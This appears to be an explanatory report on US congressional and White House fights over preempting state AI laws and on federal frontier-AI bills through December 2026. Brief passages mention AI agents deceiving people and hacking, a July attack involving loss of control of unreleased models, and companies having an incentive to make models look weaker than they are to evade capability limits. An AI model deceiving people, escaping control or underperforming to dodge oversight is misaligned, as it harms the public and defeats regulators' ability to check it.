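### How the moratorium passed the House and failed in the Senate

The House text would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. The ban also covered laws on automated decision systems, including software that produces a score to guide a decision. IAPP reported that a late change exempted laws with criminal penalties.

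Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium a "giveaway to big tech" and tried unsuccessfully to remove it on 14 May. On 22 May the House passed it by 215 votes to 214 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Members were voting on the whole bill, so the result does not show that most of them wanted a moratorium. Some, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said they would not support the final bill if it kept the AI provision.

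Putting the moratorium in a budget bill meant the Senate could pass it by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule lets any senator object to provisions that are not about the budget, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Obernolte argued that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of spending $500 million on federal computer systems. This argument was weak, since the government can buy computers regardless of what California's laws require.

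Senator Cruz's committee therefore rewrote the provision in June to make it look more like a budget measure, as MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* explains. States that enforced AI laws would risk losing money from a federal program for expanding broadband. Reason says the condition applied to $500 million in new funding, but Senator Cantwell said the version released on 25 June put $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

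The difference matters because the new version technically gave states a choice. Divided equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which California could easily give up to keep its AI laws. An equal share of $42 billion is $840 million, which few governors would refuse.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium from the start. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), the moratorium could have stopped Tennessee from enforcing its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education. In the last days of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, an important issue for artists. The compromise would have kept the broadband condition.

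The deal lasted less than a day, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Critics doubted that the exemptions would protect much, because the text still targeted state laws that burdened the use of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected this to lead to many lawsuits and a new kind of patchwork. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that limits online platforms' liability for what their users post.

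Blackburn then withdrew her support. She told the Senate that it had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", listed bills on privacy and digital replicas that it had not passed, and said that the states had acted. She joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate approved it 99–1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025)). Thom Tillis cast the only vote against the amendment, according to Inside Privacy.

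### What the 99–1 vote shows

The moratorium had more support than the vote suggests, since Cruz, who had proposed it, was among the 99 senators who voted to remove it.

Andrews counts four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had openly opposed the moratorium from the beginning. Republicans held 53 seats, so if the other 47 senators all voted for the amendment, these four would bring the total to 51, just enough to pass it. Without Blackburn the vote would have been 50–50, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. By that count, Blackburn's change of mind decided the matter, though other Republicans may have had private doubts. Once the amendment was sure to pass, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to go on record against popular state laws.

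Senators also had different reasons for opposing it. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and some worried about losing broadband grants. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Senators could oppose it for any of these reasons without having a view on whether AI could escape human control, so the vote is poor evidence that 99 senators wanted AI safety rules.

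Opposition to the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws suggests that such laws could attract a broad coalition. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Its supporters included Microsoft, Meta and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

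The vote made the first frontier safety law possible, although senators were mostly thinking about deepfakes and broadband. Newsom signed that law, SB 53, three months after the vote. If the House text had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

### The defense bill and Trump's executive order

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the collapse of Republican support might deter Congress from trying again soon. But in September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a bill for a five-year moratorium on new state mandates (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order*, 2025). By 17 November House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump backed the idea the next day, saying that state overregulation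 threatened the economic growth AI was producing (Alvarez, 2025).

Congress had still not adopted a national standard when Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), combines the patchwork and competition arguments, and claims that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a race for supremacy. It also accuses states of forcing "ideological bias" into AI models, citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. It told federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

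- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states some of their remaining broadband funds, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- **Federal standards.** The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

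The second measure revived part of the broadband condition that the Senate had removed five months earlier.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, and an agency can override it only with authority from Congress. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

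The order's exemption for child safety laws is narrower than often described. It applies only to the legislation that Trump's advisers were to recommend to Congress, which could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or the state's own use of AI. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following July, so the threat did not stop either state. It may have discouraged other legislators from introducing bills, which would be much harder to detect.

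### The White House proposals of March 2026

The White House published the recommendations in March as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. But states could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers a matter of interstate commerce, foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalise developers when someone else used the developers' models to break the law.

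The White House thus offered to protect many of the state laws that had mattered most to senators in 2025, while asking Congress to override laws like SB 53 and proposing little to replace them. National security agencies would study frontier models and plan for any concerns, but Congress would not create a new body to write AI rules. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that the White House framework was a non-binding list of suggestions.

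Blackburn had published her own draft of a national AI law two days before the framework. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and would have repealed Section 230. Her support for national rules is consistent with her opposition to a moratorium that left a gap. In her July 2025 speech, she complained that Congress had passed nothing.

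### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preemption.

The draft bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws about activities after a model's deployment (The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Rep. Lori Trahan's office said in an explanatory document (2026) that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill itself drew no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting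 it.

Much of the replacement resembled SB 53, including the safety frameworks, the revenue threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk. The Democrats who said in 2025 that state laws could inform federal ones were evidently right. The draft went beyond SB 53 by requiring outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, but the federal government could take over by filing its own case, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

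The sponsors wrote in a joint op-ed that a lasting policy had to be "written by both parties" (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The draft drew opposition from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The leaders of unions representing teachers and flight attendants gave the draft a "hard no". The industry group NetChoice disliked the audits, and the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements for companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

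Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime" in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

Carson makes a good point, because AI changes faster than Congress acts. A state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the three years to end. The sponsors could answer that three years is much shorter than ten and that their audits were stricter than California's, which were voluntary.

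Some critics exaggerated the threat to children. MacKenzie, writing for Carson's group, warned that the draft threatened laws protecting children, artists and civil rights. But most of California's rules for companion chatbots concern products already in use, so they would probably have survived. A rule about what a company may train a model on might not have survived. The draft threatened artists more concretely because it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which can help artists find out whether a company used their work.

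The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the bill as the FRONTIER Act in July. It would now override state rules only on the catastrophic risks the bill covers, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to overriding state safeguards in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

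### What had changed by December 2026

| Proposal | What it would have overridden | What states would have kept |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI rules, for 10 years | Laws with criminal penalties |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | AI rules, for 5 years, with broadband money at stake | Some laws on children and likenesses |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and some on its use | General laws, zoning, the state's own use of AI |
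| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for 3 years | Laws on use and deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks the bill covered | Child safety, privacy and consumer laws |
| Three leading frontier bills, December 2026 | No stronger state law | Stronger laws of all kinds |

As sponsors of preemption bills exempted more of the popular state laws, the laws still at risk were increasingly the frontier safety rules. Concern for children helped defeat a general moratorium, but it was not a reason to keep SB 53 once a bill exempted child safety laws.

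In December, neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor the new MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had been willing to override state laws on frontier AI in June, but no longer was by December.

The shift is clearest among Democrats. Only one of the three proposals had a Republican sponsor, and Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking. Democrats had just won both chambers, so they had less need to offer preemption to attract Republican votes. They may still need it to get 60 votes in the Senate or Trump's signature. Companies value a uniform national rule, so preemption is one of the few things supporters of strict federal rules can offer them in return.

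### Why the competition argument failed here

Opponents of a pause win whenever Congress does nothing, and so do opponents of preemption. Supporters of preemption had to win votes with the argument about competition with China, while opponents of a pause have not had to, because Sanders's bill has never come to a vote. The argument may therefore have looked stronger against a pause than it was, and the rejection of preemption does not necessarily mean that lawmakers had stopped believing it.

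The argument about China was also less relevant to most of the laws at stake in 2025. Unlike a pause, Tennessee's deepfake laws do not stop anyone from training a model, so a senator could worry about China and still vote to keep them. Supporters of the moratorium had to argue that many small rules would together slow American companies enough to matter, which is plausible but much harder to show. The moratorium would also have taken existing powers away from governors and attorneys general of both parties, who could tell their senators which laws their states would lose.

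The lack of federal rules also mattered, but it can't fully explain the opposition, since the June 2026 draft included some and critics still fiercely opposed it. Many of them did not trust Congress to keep its rules up to date once states could no longer act.

The competition argument for preemption could get stronger if states pass stricter laws. Complying with SB 53 takes little time away from training, but California officials have since recommended a cap on recursive self-improvement, which might directly slow the leading American companies. If California passed such a cap, members of Congress who wanted to override it could make almost the same argument about China that they make against a national pause.

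## National security testing and the federal bills

Politicians who reject a pause because of China sometimes cite national security as a reason to accept other controls. Senator Cruz, for example, argued against regulating AI in 2025. By September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of an unsafe model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz wrote on X that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

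### What the security framing makes possible

Supporters of national security testing describe a frontier model as a possible weapon that might help a terrorist design a virus or a foreign government break into a power grid. The government already tests and restricts dangerous technology, so a senator who dislikes regulation can support doing the same for AI without defending regulation in general.

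This framing also fits the argument about competition with China. Testing a finished model does not stop a company from training the next one. If officials block a release, the American developer still has the model, but Chinese companies can't access it to train their own models on its outputs. Blocking a release might therefore protect the American lead, although the developer would lose revenue it could have spent on further research.

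Security concerns helped bring at least one Democrat into a deal. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. But the announcement provided new information as well as a new way of presenting the issue, so her decision is weak evidence about the effect of framing alone. Cruz's position is also hard to interpret. The bill he was negotiating would override state AI laws, which he had wanted since 2025, and he may have accepted the blocking power in exchange.

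The main drawback of treating AI as a security matter is secrecy. If officials classify their test results, the public may never learn that a model failed. Trahan told a Washington audience in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", Roll Call reported. She did not want it "buried inside the national security apparatus". Two other bills would give the work to the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, and to Homeland Security. These departments know more than Commerce about weapons and emergencies, but they are used to working in private.

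### The June 2026 executive order

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order on government access to new models before their release. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan say it calls on developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Conner's October analysis calls the result a de facto licensing system.

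The best evidence for Conner's view is how OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that summer. OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the models could do. At their request, it first offered the models only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available as soon as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this formalised a practice of government approval for new frontier models.

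Under a licensing system, a company has to ask permission and can't go ahead if the answer is no. OpenAI did in effect ask permission, but nobody knows what would have happened if it had ignored the answer. Its compliance was only partly voluntary, because the Commerce Department had shown in June that it was willing to use export controls to force the newest models from Anthropic, a competitor, off the market.

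AI executives had already complained about this improvised oversight. A statute would normally give them published standards, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Senator Hawley approved of the administration's informal testing but told Roll Call he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

A more formal process could also leave the government with less power. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. This could happen because officials currently improvise with broad powers, and a statute might confine them to narrower ones.

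The administration has continued to expand its oversight without a statute. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax.

### The main proposals in Congress

No federal law sets safety rules for frontier models. These are the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026:

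| Proposal | Test | Enforcement power | Effect on state law | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department programme, including outside evaluators | No release until a model meets the criteria | No override reported | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Introduced September 2025 |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Its main requirement is a "kill switch" | Homeland Security can order a shutdown in certain emergencies | No override reported | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Unveiled July 2026 |
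| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks | Senators disagree about who should test | Duty of care; government can block a release, subject to court challenge | Would override state AI laws | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Talks stalled in September without a published text |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Trahan, a Democrat; a Republican co-led the July version | First version introduced July 2026, since revised |
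| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Schiff, a Democrat | Announced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block releases and issue emergency halts | Leaves stronger state laws in place | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |

Many of these proposals have sponsors from both parties, but introducing a bill is easier than getting it through committee, and passing both chambers is harder still. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Saxena's summary mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and audit requirements for advanced developers, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders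 for a vote on their bill a year after introducing it (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Under their bill, the Energy Department's programme would examine a system's training data and weights and use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Developers would get feedback, and the results would inform later rules, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The text of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists national security first among the risks, but also includes civil liberties and the labour market.

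Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could include licensing or a new agency. According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that wants a halt to superintelligence development, the department would assess whether AI could reach superintelligence, and the options for "preventing or managing" it would include nationalisation. MIRI welcomed this as a sign that the senators took the danger seriously.

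The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied mainly on disclosure and outside checks. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deployed a new model, but could redact trade secrets and security details, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Commerce Department would license the independent organisations that check the largest developers.

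The July bill would also have closed the gap that kept the attack on Hugging Face outside California's SB 53. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a close reading of the bill on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four definitions of an incident require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The same post criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. The revised version partly addresses this by adding a power to block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have little way of knowing beforehand what might get a model blocked.

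The proposals also differ over who should do the testing. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, independent organisations would check the companies. Auditors who depend on an industry for their income may hesitate to fail a client. To guard against this, the July version of FRONTIER called for Congress's own auditors to report each year on whether the organisations remained independent. The SAFE AI draft avoids the problem by having government staff test the models, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire testers.

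In September, a day after Amodei made a similar proposal, Schiff argued for monitors inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) said the monitors should be "truly independent" and that a law was needed to make every company accept them. He called the summer's incidents "science fiction come to life". In December, he presented his MONITOR Act as "commonsense regulations" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as making the Trump administration's current approach official.

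### How these powers differ from a pause

The duty of care in the Senate draft resembles the one that KOSA, the children's online safety bill, would place on platforms. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators also debated letting the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent them, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company could start training whenever it liked, but might later have to show that its precautions were reasonable.

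Approval before release puts the burden on the company earlier, because even a careful company has to satisfy an evaluator before customers can use its model. The company can still train its next model while it waits. If a review takes 60 days and a company finishes a new model every six months, each model reaches the public two months later, but the company can still release two models a year.

| Rule | Training a new model | Using it inside the company | Releasing it |
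|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Allowed with reasonable precautions | Allowed with reasonable precautions | Allowed with reasonable precautions |
| Approval before release | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Approval before any use | Allowed | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Limit on growth in capabilities | Allowed up to the limit | Allowed up to the limit | Allowed up to the limit |
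| Pause | Stopped | No new model to use | No new model to release |

A rule that covers only releases would miss unreleased models like those behind the July attack. The SAFE AI draft would have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them internally, as well as before release. This testing could slow development in the same way as the waiting periods the AI Futures Project modeled, since companies now use their newest models to help build the next ones.

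Requiring approval can also amount to a pause if the standards are too hard to meet. If Congress required proof that a model could never escape human control, no developer could provide it, and few would spend billions of dollars training models they could not sell. A senator needs to know the standard for approval to predict how much a licensing bill would slow AI, but these bills mostly leave that standard to an agency.

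The SAFE AI draft's power over the speed of development is the hardest measure to classify. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could also apply to what goes into making a model, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues say that this power, combined with the power to require meaningful human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

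Suppose the best models' scores on some agreed test have been rising by 12 points a year. A limit of 20 points a year would change nothing, and a limit of 6 would halve the pace. If CAISI set the limit at zero, it would impose a pause without Congress having voted for one. The same clause could produce a guardrail, a slowdown or a pause, depending on who ran the agency. An administration that opposed any slowdown could leave the power unused.

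A limit on capabilities would also be hard to enforce. The regulator would need a test that measured progress reliably, and a company near its limit would have an incentive to make its model look weaker than it was. Efficiency gains would weaken a limit on computing power, just as they weaken compute thresholds.

The sponsors introduced their plan in much milder terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy said companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before wide use. She liked that the bill brought in outsiders to check the companies' work and left Utah free to set its own safeguards. Jacobs, a California Democrat, emphasised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Neither they nor the third sponsor,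 Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, mentioned slowing AI down. Their mild language may have helped keep a Republican on board, but the protection for state laws is an equally good explanation for her support.

Opponents will probably notice the clause if the bill reaches a vote, because a cap on American companies invites the competition argument. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but supporters of a pause object that most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028.

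### Why the Senate talks stalled

In early September the negotiations between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz looked promising. On 10 September Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they disagreed about how far it should go. Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown the day after that second report, so it did not start the dispute.

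One disagreement was about testing. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, and Stan describes the fight as one over who would run the tests. This matters because the government's power to block a model is of little use if officials have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do.

The plan to override state laws was another obstacle. Even with every Republican vote, the bill would have needed several more Democrats to reach 60 votes. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed both a light-touch approach and overriding state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. On 15 September she told the Senate that industry should not be able to do what it wants, and called for "independent testing and real safeguards".

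The next day Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders their minimum demands: binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The Senate draft's treatment of state laws conflicted with the last demand. After a summer of hacking by AI agents, these groups had less reason to settle for a modest bill.

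Republican leaders were not pushing hard for a vote either. Roll Call reported that Thune thought his bill with Klobuchar was the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, his deputy, did not think any solution had reached "the point that it's going to have a vote", and mentioned the tight schedule and other priorities. Several senators said their party's weekly policy lunch had not covered AI regulation in any depth, two days after Trump began attacking the warnings.

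Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought a broad AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. He planned to ask the Senate to pass a much narrower bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that this bill would require a kill switch controlled by the companies. The company that profits from a dangerous model would therefore decide whether to shut it down.

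The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," said Cruz, who added that he was frustrated. He had contributed to the delay by cancelling a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. As senators began their last week before the midterms, Congress seemed likely to pass only one AI measure, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

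None of these senators publicly blamed Trump for the impasse. His opposition may still have contributed to it, because Republicans had little reason to take a difficult vote on a bill he might veto. But Klobuchar's demand for government testing and the dispute over state laws would have divided the negotiators even if he had stayed silent.

### The new House caucus

In December, George Whitesides, Don Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek describes it as the first congressional caucus to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI while keeping America competitive and innovative. Whitesides said that AI had to be "safe, secure, and controllable" and that the caucus's members would build bipartisan agreement on guardrails that "reduce the most serious risks".

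The caucus has not endorsed a bill and has no formal power to bring one to a vote. Its members can recruit co-sponsors and help colleagues understand the subject, which may be useful because nobody has yet assembled a House majority for a frontier AI law.

The founders' proposals are a better guide to what they might support than the caucus's general aims. Moran's bill with Ted Lieu would let Homeland Security order shutdowns, which Lieu says is necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moran has also urged Republicans to offer voters safeguards that still let America move fast. Beyer sponsors the SAFE AI draft, which would limit the growth of capabilities. He and Moran can easily agree on an emergency shutdown, but Beyer's draft would also let regulators slow AI down when there is no emergency.

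## Politicians who came to support a pause

A few members of Congress want to stop AI development first and agree on safeguards afterwards. Bernie Sanders has gone furthest. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He announced his plan for a ban on 3 September 2026, nine days before Amodei published his essay, so the essay can't have prompted it.

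### Sanders's three proposals

Sanders has proposed three restrictions in two bills:

| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium (March 2026) | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Training and selling AI with existing equipment | When Congress passes a list of laws and expressly ends it |
| Pause (September 2026) | Development of advanced AI | Less advanced AI | When a new federal department has set its rules |
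| Ban on superintelligence (September 2026) | Superintelligence and systems with certain dangerous abilities | Other systems, once the pause ends | Never |

Sanders's data center bill is a slowdown under the definitions used here, because companies could keep training models on the chips they have. The draft, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need.

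To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to require federal review of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. It would also have to ensure that new data centers create union jobs, have the consent of nearby communities, receive no subsidies, and do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Passing all of that could take many years.

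The draft would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the draft would nearly end American sales of AI chips abroad, to allies as well as to China. The ban partly answers the objection that companies would build their data centers elsewhere.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 24 June. It has nine cosponsors, all Democrats: Jim McGovern, Rashida Tlaib, Bonnie Watson Coleman, Adelita Grijalva, Terri Sewell, Jesús García, Daniel Goldman, Steve Cohen and André Carson. Together with Ocasio-Cortez, they make up about 2% of the House.

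The September bill, which Sanders wrote with Greg Casar, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. AI agents had already deceived people that summer, so the ban might cover existing models unless developers could remove that ability. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

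Sanders presents the pause partly as a way to enforce promises the companies have already made. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta and OpenAI saying they would stop development if they could not make it safe, and a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. These promises are a good argument against a company that says a pause is impossible in principle. But each company promised to stop based on its own judgement of the danger, while the bill would stop all of them at once.

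Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). These employees could lose money or even their jobs in a pause, so regulatory capture is unlikely to explain their support.

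In his December speech, Sanders accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said "I would rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He puts the burden of proof on the companies, whereas Johnson puts it on supporters of a pause. His argument works only if pausing is the safer choice, which people who fear Chinese dominance deny.

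### Slotkin's case from national security

In an interview with Popli on 6 December, Elissa Slotkin, who worked for the CIA and the Pentagon before entering Congress, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, data center construction and sales of powerful chips to China. Her opponents argue that the United States can't stop because AI matters so much to national power. Slotkin agrees that AI is that powerful, but says this makes it too dangerous to leave without limits.

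The chip ban makes it harder to dismiss her as soft on China. A senator who takes the race seriously can object to her pause on American models but will struggle to defend the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. The ban is also the easiest part of her plan to carry out, because the administration could impose it under existing export controls.

Slotkin's model for oversight is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946 with members from both chambers and both parties. She told Time that the country had experience taking a dangerous new technology and "putting left and right limits around it". In a post the next day, Slotkin (2026) called a similar committee on AI "the first step" and said it should have "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry.

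Unlike most joint committees, the original committee could send the same bill to both chambers, though it could not pass laws by itself. A new joint committee might help with AI, because AI bills now go to several committees whose leaders want different things. But those leaders would have to give up some power, and Democrats who are about to become chairs may not want to.

The nuclear precedent is a stronger argument for the committee than for the pause. The United States kept developing nuclear weapons after 1946, and the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The government also controlled the country's supply of nuclear material in 1946, whereas private companies own the most advanced AI models. Critics later accused the committee of promoting the nuclear industry it was meant to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

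### Support on the populist right

Steve Bannon, who holds no office, is the best-known supporter of a halt on the right. He signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call reported that he and Sanders appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. His appearance does not mean that he supports Sanders's bill, since Lori Trahan, who was promoting guardrails, also spoke there.

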